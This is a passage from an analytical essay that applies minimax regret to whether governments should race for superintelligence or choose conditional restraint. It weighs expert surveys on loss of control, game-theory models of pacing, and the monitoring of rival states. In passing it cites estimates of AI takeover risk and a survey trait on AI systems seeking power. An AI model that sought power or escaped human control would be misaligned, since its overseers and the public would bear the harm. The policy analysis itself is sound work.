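The same 3.0% separated determined racers from opportunists in the earlier section on rivals, because the trade-off is the same. A determined racer starts an avoidable race to gain a head start, and a government below the switching point starts one to avoid giving its rival a head start. So a government that races under this rule would be a determined racer if it were in its rival's position.

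The formula holds under these conditions:

- Monitoring deters the opportunist, and the determined racer races openly. If a rival can race in secret, conditional restraint has a larger regret and the switching point is higher.
- Starting late costs more than monitoring does. Otherwise v is the largest regret of conditional restraint, and the switching point is v / (1 − W/2 + C), or 0.8% with v at 0.02.
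- Racing is the best reply to a racer, which is true at the baseline up to 28.6%.
- A country that holds back and wins is certain to keep control.

Choosing the wrong strategy near the switching point adds little to a government's maximum regret. Racing when r is really 5% makes it 0.054 higher than necessary, and choosing conditional restraint when r is really 1% makes it 0.053 higher. With larger errors about r, wrongly racing is worse than wrongly choosing conditional restraint, because the regret from racing keeps growing with r, while that from conditional restraint stays at or below 0.08 until r is almost 32%.

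### The risk that remains under restraint

The last of the four conditions is the least realistic, since a careful developer could also lose control. Suppose restraint leaves a 5% risk. Mutual restraint then pays 0.60 − 2.6 × 0.05 = 0.47, and the regret from racing against a cooperative rival is 2.6 × (r − 0.05). Setting this equal to 0.08 × (1 − r) gives:

r = (0.08 + 0.13) / 2.68 = 7.8%

| Risk under restraint | Switching point | Difference |
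|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0 points |
| 5% | 7.8% | 2.8 points |
| 10% | 12.7% | 2.7 points |
| 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 points |

The choice therefore depends on how much risk racing adds, and hardly at all on how high the risk is under restraint. A pessimist who puts the chance of losing control at 60% under restraint and 61% in a race should race, while an optimist who puts the figures at 0.5% and 4% should choose conditional restraint.

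*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to expect a large difference. It argues that a race would leave less time to work on alignment, draw money and people away from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. It also predicts more secrecy and looser restraints on programmers.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is one of the few people who have published estimates for both cases. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety, and at 75% if developers make almost no effort. If restraint leaves a 7% risk, the switching point is a 9.8% risk under racing. The risk from a race would probably fall between his two estimates, since even a hurried developer might use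 a few months' lead to work on safety, but it would have to be very close to the lower one for minimax regret to select racing.

Daniel Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about restraint. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a 2026 interview, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the verified slowdown in Plan A happens. This figure shouldn't be combined with the baseline r of 15%, which is another source's estimate for racing. Combining them would put the switching point at 17.5%, above r, and so seem to favour racing, even though Kokotajlo thinks every alternative to Plan A is worse. The difference between the two risks is meaningful only if both estimates come from the same person or model.

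Researchers also disagree about whether slowing everyone down would help. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. The answers cover AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so they don't show that 39% thought speed was safe, but they do suggest that many researchers see a downside to delay. Roussel and colleagues' formula assumes that waiting has no downside. If each country lost 0.06 by waiting, a tenth of the value of mutual restraint, the switching point would rise from 3.0% to 5.2%.

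### When r is a range

An official may say only that r is between 0 and 20%. Minimax regret can handle this range by treating each combination of rival type and value of r as a separate state of the world. Racing then has a maximum regret of 0.52, when the rival is cooperative and r is 20%. Conditional restraint has a maximum regret of 0.08, when the rival is a determined racer and r is zero.

If the range starts at zero, the rule selects racing only when the upper bound is below 0.08 / 2.6, or 3.1%. Whoever sets the upper bound therefore largely decides which strategy the rule selects.

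This looks like a fault, because an opponent of racing could win the argument by insisting that 20% is possible without showing that it is at all likely. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that r is zero and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The average is 3.0%, at which racing and conditional restraint almost tie. But if the official's colleagues record this view as "between 0 and 30%", they leave out the official's belief that r is probably zero, and racing loses by a wide margin, with a maximum regret of 0.78.

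Someone with credible probabilities for r should use their average, because every payoff in the table is linear in r and so expected payoffs depend only on that average. The range is for officials who have no such probabilities. For them, upper bounds of 5%, 10% and 30% all lead to conditional restraint, so the dispute is mainly about whether anyone can rule out a risk above about 3%.

The weights that Dominitz and Manski proposed for doubtful states offer a compromise. An official who considers r = 20% far-fetched could multiply the regret there by a weight below 1. The weight would have to be under about 0.15 to bring racing's regret of 0.52 below 0.08. At r = 10%, it would have to be under about 0.31. The official would have to defend the weight, but the disagreement would be explicit.

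More discussion may not narrow the range much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which sceptics and people concerned about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved substantially towards the other. The researchers expected that learning the answer to one of their best short-term questions would close the gap by only about one point. The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years through population decline, very low well-being or extinction, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

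Savage interpreted minimax regret as a way for a group to decide, which suits such a disagreement. If one minister thinks r is zero and another thinks it is 20%, conditional restraint has a regret of at most 0.08 by the first minister's estimate, while racing could have a regret of 0.52 by the second's.

### What AI researchers estimated

Grace and colleagues' survey is the main source for the 15% baseline. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and asked random groups of them three similar questions about extinction. In the most general question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean was 16.2%,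 far above the median because a minority of the answers were very high.

Another question is closer to r, because it asked about humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The median of its 661 answers was 10%. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance was 51% on this question, 47% on the general question and 41% on the third. Answers were higher on the question about control than on the general one, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The questions went to different random groups of people, and the more specific wording may have made the danger easier to imagine.

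Roussel and colleagues justify their 15% partly by the fact that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of such disasters. But the share of researchers who give a high estimate is not an estimate of the risk. They also cite an earlier survey in which the chances of bad and extremely bad outcomes added up to 31%, though a bad outcome need not involve losing control. Their figure is close to the mean answer to the general question, so it is reasonable as an average view, but there is little evidence for choosing 15% over 5% or 25%.

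None of these questions was conditional on a race, so the risk in a race could be much higher than the survey answers. Suppose a researcher puts the overall risk at 5%, and thinks that a race is as likely as not and that restraint would leave a 1% risk. The implied risk in a race is then 9%, because the average of 9% and 1% is 5%. The questions also include the possibility that nobody ever builds superintelligence, whereas r applies only once a racing country has built it, which is another reason to expect r to be higher than the answers. On the other hand, the general question includes disasters caused by people misusing AI, which is a reason to expect r to be lower.

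Even so, most respondents gave at least 5%. With no risk left under restraint, that is already above the switching point.

### Newer estimates, and how close they come to a race

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks a standing group of experts for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 members from industry, academia and policy. In May and June 2026 the organisers asked members how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

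The last two columns below use the slow-progress figure as the risk under restraint and the rapid-progress figure as the risk in a race.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Maximum regret, racing | Maximum regret, conditional restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.024 | 0.079 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 0.208 | 0.072 |

On these figures, a government would race if it cared only about the next few years, but not if it looked ahead to 2050 or 2100. But the scenarios match the strategies only loosely. Restraint in Roussel and colleagues' model only postpones superintelligence, whereas the slow scenario describes much weaker AI, so part of the difference in risk comes from how powerful the AI is rather than from haste. Forecasters did say in their explanations that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The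 definition of catastrophe also leaves out any loss of control that kills few people.

The panel has been slow to anticipate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, made in April and May, of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, but the evaluation group METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. This makes the rapid scenario, with its higher risks, harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that the panel's risk estimates are too low.

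A few estimates come nearer to assuming a race, though from less representative people. *Views on AI Existential Risk* adapted Grace and colleagues' general question for the audience of a Harvard event and added a note that development would be "unimpeded". The median answer before the event fell between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the gap with AI researchers partly to who chose to attend, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the added word. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects individual researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's condition is the closest to a race, but a government can't set r from one person's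 estimate.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. If current trends continue, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The risks range from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, so we can infer little about r from the count.

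*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models gave a median estimate of 10%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their estimates vary much less than those of human experts, but models trained on similar writing would tend to agree even if that writing were wrong.

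### The case for a very low risk

Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, have given some of the lowest figures. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 3%, with a confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. The superforecasters' median is far below the switching point, and the experts' interval extends well above and below it. But extinction is a narrower event than loss of control, so r could be higher than either median even if both were right.

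Many AI researchers also think outsiders exaggerate the danger. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Their survey also asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance.

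One sceptical argument is that AI will change the world too slowly to escape control, because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have much effect. Some forecasters in LEAP's 2026 survey expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that being hard to conceive of does not make a threat improbable, and gives the example of viruses before modern medicine.

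These arguments support doubting superintelligence more than they support racing for it. The risk r applies only once somebody has won the race, so doubts about whether superintelligence will arrive don't lower it. Weak AI might be easy to control, but Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that winning a race for it would also be worth less. If W is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the switching point falls to about 0.7%.

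Some writers suggest that even a very powerful AI could be safe, because a superintelligence might adopt the values that people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and that an AI might recognise such values without acting on them. A more modest possibility is that ordinary engineering will solve the control problem without slowing AI development. If so, racing adds almost no risk and minimax regret selects racing. This position is coherent, but it requires confidence that racing adds less than about three percentage points of risk, and most of the estimates above don't support that.

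### Fudenberg and Koh's three levels of danger

So far the rival has behaved the same way whatever the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both sides respond to the danger and to each other. Each of the two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while safety research moves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The danger begins once the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and it may grow with the distance between them.

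Until a disaster strikes, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capabilities and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the edge of safety as bad as it is under the actual, changing rate. They compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always goes at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind catches up, the leader chooses whether to wait, and firms that are level advance together at the speed of safety research.

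| Effective hazard | Which strategy can be an equilibrium | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the danger is smaller than that, both firms are better off racing, and neither will stick to pacing. β does not appear in the upper limit because that limit concerns a leader whose rival will race anyway. The leader gives up growth from its own development by slowing down, and it gains if the danger it avoids is larger than that growth.

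Between the limits, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead and is exactly level with safety research. If its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. Slowing down is worse because the leader gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

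These limits can't be converted into values of r, because they compare a rate of disaster with a rate of profit growth. But the model does show why racing can persist at the lowest level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose profit by going slowly, so a small danger doesn't justify the delay, even when each firm is sure the other would also go slowly. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, by contrast, any risk at all makes mutual restraint better than a mutual race.

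Pacing doesn't guarantee safety either. AI that is already ahead of safety research remains dangerous during a pause, and if the gap is too wide, firms that follow the pacing strategy race because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A government that waits for proof of a high risk before it slows down could act too late.

When firms can also respond to everything that has happened so far, a low hazard still leads to permanent racing if they care little enough about the distant future. At an intermediate hazard, the threat to race forever if either firm stops pacing can keep both of them pacing. This strategy is close to conditional restraint, and it works because the threat to race is credible at that level of danger. Firms can sometimes do better than pacing by taking turns to develop riskier AI. Fudenberg and Koh also find some value in one-sided restraint. Under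 certain conditions, a firm can pause alone and rely on its rival's wish to avoid disaster, which limits how likely a disaster can be in any equilibrium.

All of this assumes that each firm can see how advanced the other is. But AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside knows about them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. The rival first sees the model when it is deployed, which is also when it first affects profits and danger. A firm that secretly goes to full speed gains a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g. If safety research moves at half of full speed (g = 0.5), a six-month lag gives a cheater a lead of three months of full-speed development.

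The effect of the lag depends on the level of danger. When the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the lag is, and when it is high, pacing can survive any lag. At an intermediate hazard, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. With the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a danger that stays constant once AI is ahead of safety, their formula gives these limits, which are new calculations:

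| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives, in the model's units of time |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the tolerable lag about seven times as long. Two rivals who believe the danger is moderate therefore need to see each other's progress much sooner than two who believe it is serious. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. But racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag, because if two firms are level and one slows down alone, the other still gets ahead of safety research and the danger is just as great.

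## Which other assumptions reverse the choice

The switching point of 3.0% is far below the baseline risk of 15%, but it depends on the baseline values of all the other assumptions. A supporter of racing could accept the 15% and dispute one of those values. The calculations below are again new, and their numbers are illustrative.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption, except the last, which changes three. The rivals otherwise behave as before, and monitoring still works.

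| Assumption | Minimax regret selects racing if r is below |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.0% |
| Late-start penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 5.8% |
| Cost of loss of control (C) of 0 instead of 2 | 11.8% |
| C of 10 | 0.7% |
| Winner's advantage (W) of 1 instead of 0.8 | 3.8% |
| W of 0.5 | 1.8% |
| A cooperative rival holds back even while the government races | 5.6% |
| Restraint costs 0.1 in delayed benefits | 6.7% |
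| Restraint costs 0.2 in delayed benefits | 10.4% |
| C of 0, late-start penalty of 0.2 and delay cost of 0.1 together | 34% |

The rows for W, C and the late-start penalty come straight from the formula for r*. The others need some further working.

Suppose that waiting for safer AI costs each country 0.1. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.50 instead of 0.60. Racing against a cooperative rival still pays 0.60 − 2.6r, so its regret is 0.50 − (0.60 − 2.6r), or 2.6r − 0.10. A determined racer never keeps the agreement, so nobody waits in that column, and the regret of conditional restraint there is still 0.08 × (1 − r). The two regrets are equal when:

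2.6r − 0.10 = 0.08 − 0.08r, so r = 0.18 / 2.68 = 6.7%

Now remove the delay cost, and suppose that the cooperative rival is so afraid of losing control that it holds back even while the government races. (By the payoffs used here, it would have to put r above 28.6%.) Racing against this rival pays 0.84 − 2.4r, which at low risk is more than the 0.58 from conditional restraint. Conditional restraint therefore has a regret of 0.26 − 2.4r in the cooperative column, because the government has passed up an easy win. The opportunist still responds to racing by racing, so racing has its largest regret there, 0.58 − (0.60 − 2.6r), or 2.6r − 0.02. These are equal when:

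0.26 − 2.4r = 2.6r − 0.02, so r = 0.28 / 5 = 5.6%

China may look like such a rival now, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that talk of a race could push it into racing, which would make the assumption false. At the baseline risk of 15%, the assumption makes little difference anyway, lowering racing's maximum regret only from 0.39 to 0.37.

No single change in the table raises the switching point to 15%. Setting C to 0 comes closest, and combining it with any one of the other changes that favour racing raises the switching point above 15%. It is then 17% with W at 1, 20% with a rival that stays restrained, 21% with the higher late-start penalty and 26% with a delay cost of 0.1. If C stays at 2, even a W of 1, a late-start penalty of 0.2 and a delay cost of 0.2 together give only 14.8%. A government that accepts the 15% estimate and still wants to justify racing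 by minimax regret therefore probably has to argue that losing control would not be so bad.

The 34% in the last row is less reliable than the other figures. With that row's values, if r were above about 29%, a government that caught its rival racing would do better to keep holding back than to start racing late, so its threat to race would not be credible.

### The size of the winner's advantage

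The value of winning is the most disputed number here after the risk, but changing it moves the switching point fairly little. Even if the loser gets nothing, racing is the choice only when the risk is below 3.8%. A smaller advantage from winning favours restraint, as Roussel and colleagues also find in their model, where lowering W makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

Most of the argument is about whether the winner would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think this less likely than supporters of racing assume. They picture AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29, so the winner would need a very large lead. They give several reasons why such a lead would be hard to get:

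- Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which makes it easier to catch up than to pull ahead.
- A rival can train its own models on the leader's outputs.
- A rival can steal the leader's models. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, they place AI companies at levels 2 to 3, and only level 5 would keep out the best-resourced states.
- A rival that expects to be dominated may sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

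Theft would also reduce the late-start penalty, since a country that started late could copy part of what it had missed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider none of these points conclusive. For example, AI might help companies secure their models.

Their opponents can reply that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a huge one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, answer that progress this fast would also make a country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would have no advantage over anyone.

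They summarise their view in a payoff table that gives a country 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Because they doubt that racing alone would bring a decisive advantage, they cut its payoff from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. Racing is still dominant by the definition used here, because it does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back (3 against 3) and better against one that races (1 against 0).

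Their case is much stronger if the rival responds to what the country does. Racing then gets 1 against a cooperative rival, where restraint would have got 3, so its regret is 2. If monitoring is cheap and starting late is no worse than never starting, conditional restraint has a regret of at most 1, against a determined racer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that refrains from racing makes its rivals substantially less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they consider that certainty unrealistic.

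*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a model of two competing economies to study whether an early lead would last. A leader with better AI can deploy it more widely, learn from using it, and spend the proceeds on more hardware. Imitation and the difficulty of expanding quickly counteract this. In simulations covering thousands of combinations of assumptions, the follower sometimes catches up, and sometimes even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. Sytsma therefore calls lasting dominance a robust possibility but "not an inevitability". Reinvested profits can be enough to produce it, even without self-improving AI.

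Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. If AI competition works this way, a country that discovers cheating late may never recover, and a late-start penalty of 0.1 could be too low. With W at 1 and a penalty of 0.2, the switching point is 7.4%. But Sytsma's model assumes that developers can align and control their AI, so it is evidence only about what a safe victory would be worth.

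The record so far fits either view. IFP estimates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about eight months, which suggests that followers can keep up. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a newsletter article about Sytsma's report of the same name, argues that catching up in capability is different from catching up economically. On this view, DeepSeek's success in early 2025 may have shown only that one route to dominance was temporarily closed.

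The military side is just as uncertain. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that a brilliant AI might find the easiest route through an enemy's prepared defences, but that taking it would still be far from easy. It leaves open whether an AI's speed, or some weapon nobody has thought of, could be decisive.

These sources are not all independent. Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and the paper by Roussel and colleagues that supplies the payoff formula. RAND, which published Sytsma's report, has no such connection. Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), treat the winner's advantage as something a government can reduce. They warn against an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They propose "AGI Rideout", in which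 the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. If this worked, the United States would lose less by coming second, and therefore less by holding back.

### The cost of waiting

Critics of a pause dispute the assumption that waiting has no downside. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute objected that a one-sided moratorium would delay innovation and give China a great advantage, as Roussel and colleagues report. Conditional restraint at least partly answers the objection about China, because the government starts racing if China does. The objection about delayed innovation still applies even if every country keeps the agreement.

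If a benefit loses 3% of its value for each year people wait for it, a delay cost of 0.1 in the table corresponds to a delay of about six years, and 0.2 to about fourteen. The ten-year delay in AI Futures Project's Plan A would have a delay cost of 0.15 and raise the switching point to 8.7%, nearly three times the baseline figure but still well below 15%.

Tan argues that the losses from deploying AI late are finite and recoverable, whereas deploying it too early could bring unlimited ruin. Lost economic growth can be recovered, but if a pause delayed a cure, the people who died in the meantime could not be brought back. Those deaths count in favour of racing, although possible deaths from a loss of control count against it.

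IFP takes the loss of cures and growth seriously but doubts that its version of pacing would cause much of it. Pacing would move staff and computing power away from the riskiest research, but companies could still improve AI much faster than they do today. IFP also warns that a government without a careful plan might respond to a disaster with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which would hold back harmless uses as well.

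The delay cost therefore depends on the kind of restraint. It might be close to zero for a selective limit on dangerous research, but could easily be 0.2 for a long halt to all AI development. A selective limit would be harder for inspectors to check, though, because forbidden and permitted work use the same chips.

### Whether the cost of ruin counts

Setting C to 0 moves the switching point further towards racing than any other single change in the table. This means assuming that the decision-maker considers losing control no worse than ending up with nothing. A company might reason this way, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Most economic theory about investment races similarly limits the leader's loss to the money already spent, as Tan notes.

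Tan's model, which draws on *real options* theory (the study of when to make an irreversible investment and when to wait), drops that limit. Both developers bear the full cost of ruin. The model uses these quantities:

- V is the value of AGI, and π is the chance that it is safe.
- D is the cost of ruin to each developer.
- I is what the leader invests.
- S is the share of V that goes to the follower.

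The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The term (1 − π) × D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S) × π), however large D is. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V is above (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π). The suicide region is the range of V between these two values.

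For example, if π is 0.85, I is 0.1 and S is zero, a developer prefers to deploy first once V passes 0.12. Its expected payoff is positive only if V is above 0.47 when D is 2, and only if V is above 1.88 when D is 10. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region but doesn't make developers less willing to deploy.

C also cancels out in the determined racer's column of the regret table, where conditional restraint has a regret of 0.068 at the baseline risk whatever C is. It doesn't cancel out in the cooperative column, because restraint would have prevented the race, so raising C from 0 to 10 still cuts the table's switching point from 11.8% to 0.7%. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, which amounts to keeping only the determined racer's column. A government that can't justify doing that still has reason to care about the size of the catastrophe.

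Tan also describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason to deploy first that a developer has when it believes it is safer than its rival. This premium grows as D rises. The regret table shows the same effect and a larger one in the opposite direction. Suppose the government would lose control 15% of the time if it won a race, and its rival would lose control 25% of the time if it won instead. Conditional restraint's maximum regret rises from 0.068 to 0.09, because a late start makes the careless rival more likely to win. But racing's maximum regret rises from 0.39 to 0.50, because the government may have provoked a careless rival that would otherwise have held back.

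Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to require the leader to deposit money, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To match society's interest, the deposit would have to be twice D, because ruin would harm both sides. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller deposits could still deter developers, particularly from risking accidents that people would survive.

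The other is to share the winnings, which would lower W in the regret table. With the illustrative numbers above and D at 2, the follower would have to receive about 43% of the prize. Two rival governments would need a lot of trust to believe such a promise.

### When monitoring fails

So far, conditional restraint has had the benefit of monitoring that works. At the other extreme, inspectors never find anything. The opportunist and the determined racer can then both race in secret while the government holds back, and conditional restraint becomes unconditional restraint with an added bill for inspections. At r = 15%, the results are:

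| Strategy | Payoff, cooperative rival | Payoff, opportunist or determined racer | Regret, cooperative rival | Regret, opportunist or determined racer | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Unconditional restraint | 0.60 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Conditional restraint | 0.58 | 0.076 | 0.02 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

If monitoring fails completely, minimax regret selects unconditional restraint rather than racing. A government that holds back while its rival secretly races does badly, but it would have done only 0.114 better by racing too. The regret from starting an avoidable race is more than three times as large.

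Racing is the choice only if 2.6r is less than 0.24 − 0.84r, which means r must be below 7.0%. If W is also 1, the threshold is 8.8%.

Real monitoring would fall somewhere in between. If inspectors catch a secret racer with probability d, the government starts late and gets 0.142. Otherwise it gets 0.076. Its regret against a secret racer is therefore 0.134 − 0.066d, which falls below the 0.114 of unconditional restraint once d passes 0.30. (This assumes that the government pays for monitoring only if the agreement survives. If it has already paid in full by the time it catches the rival, the threshold is 0.43.)

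| Detection probability | Racing | Unconditional restraint | Conditional restraint | Racing selected if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.114 | 0.101 | 5.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.484 | 0.088 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 3.0% |

The three middle columns give maximum regrets at r = 15%. Between 0.30 and 0.69, monitoring is worthwhile even though the opportunist still cheats, because it gives the government a chance to respond. Above 0.69 the opportunist complies, and the maximum regret of unconditional restraint jumps to 0.484 because the government could now have got 0.58 by monitoring, while the payoff from unconditional restraint hasn't changed.

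No one knows what d would be today. IFP describes verification as a field in its infancy, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide by some optimistic counts. They are developing several techniques:

- Meters attached to a data centre could record its power use, which gives clues to the kind of work its chips are doing.
- Security features built into chips could confirm how their owner is using them without exposing the owner's secrets.
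- Inspectors could re-run a small sample of a data centre's work and compare the results with what its operator declared.
- An AI inspector that both sides trust could examine confidential systems, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

None of these is mature, and none would help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. IFP expects intelligence agencies to search for hidden sites with satellites, infrared sensors, informants and records of chip sales. A large data centre is hard to conceal, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The value of d could therefore fall over time, even as inspectors improve.

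IFP thinks an agreement signed today would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres. Governments might refuse these, but the cost of monitoring alone would not reverse the choice. Even a cost of 0.1, five times the baseline, would raise the switching point only to 3.8%. This result does not extend to closing data centres, which would also delay AI's benefits.

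One of IFP's proposals could give the first real evidence about d. Teams would run AI systems on small clusters under mock agreements, with prizes for cheating undetected and for proving that others had cheated. The result would be only a rough guide, since a country hiding a programme would have far more money and many more hiding places than the teams. Suitable test clusters might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than companies spend on data centres.

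Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden models implies that the speed of detection matters as well as its accuracy, and d includes only detection that comes early enough for a response.

Good monitoring could also make a race more dangerous near its end. Tan argues that monitoring calms both sides while neither is close to AGI, because each can see that it has time to work on safety. Near the end, a lagging country might learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system in desperation. The regret table omits this effect because its rivals don't change their behaviour as the finish approaches. Tan proposes combining verification with sharing the prize, so that the lagging country has less to fear.

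### The same exercise on RAND's payoffs

The choice might still be an artefact of Roussel and colleagues' formula. Abraham and colleagues' model for RAND provides a check, since it uses a single shared cost, c, in place of the risk r. Their model has no late start and no monitoring, so the calculation adds the baseline values for both. With A = 1, B = 0.2 and x = 0.2, as before, the payoffs are:

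| Strategy | Cooperative rival | Opportunistic rival | Determined racer | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.60 − c | 0.60 − c | 0.60 − c | c |
| Unconditional restraint | 0.60 | 0.36 − c | 0.36 − c | 0.24, or 0.22 + c if larger |
| Conditional restraint | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 − c | 0.08 |

Racing has a regret of c if the rival would have held back. Conditional restraint has a regret of 0.08 if the rival races, which is the late-start penalty of 0.1 multiplied by the 0.8 gap between coming first and second. Racing therefore minimizes maximum regret only if c is below 0.08.

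In Roussel and colleagues' formula, a mutual race is worse than mutual restraint by 2.6r. Setting 2.6r equal to 0.08 gives a switching point of 3.1%, almost the same as the 3.0% found earlier. The figures differ slightly because a head start in their formula has value only if the winner keeps control, so its value falls slightly as r rises, whereas in RAND's model it is always worth 0.08.

The two models differ on whether two racers create more danger than one, but this doesn't affect the result as long as monitoring works. Against a determined racer, racing and conditional restraint both end with two racers, so the calculation doesn't involve comparing two racers with one.

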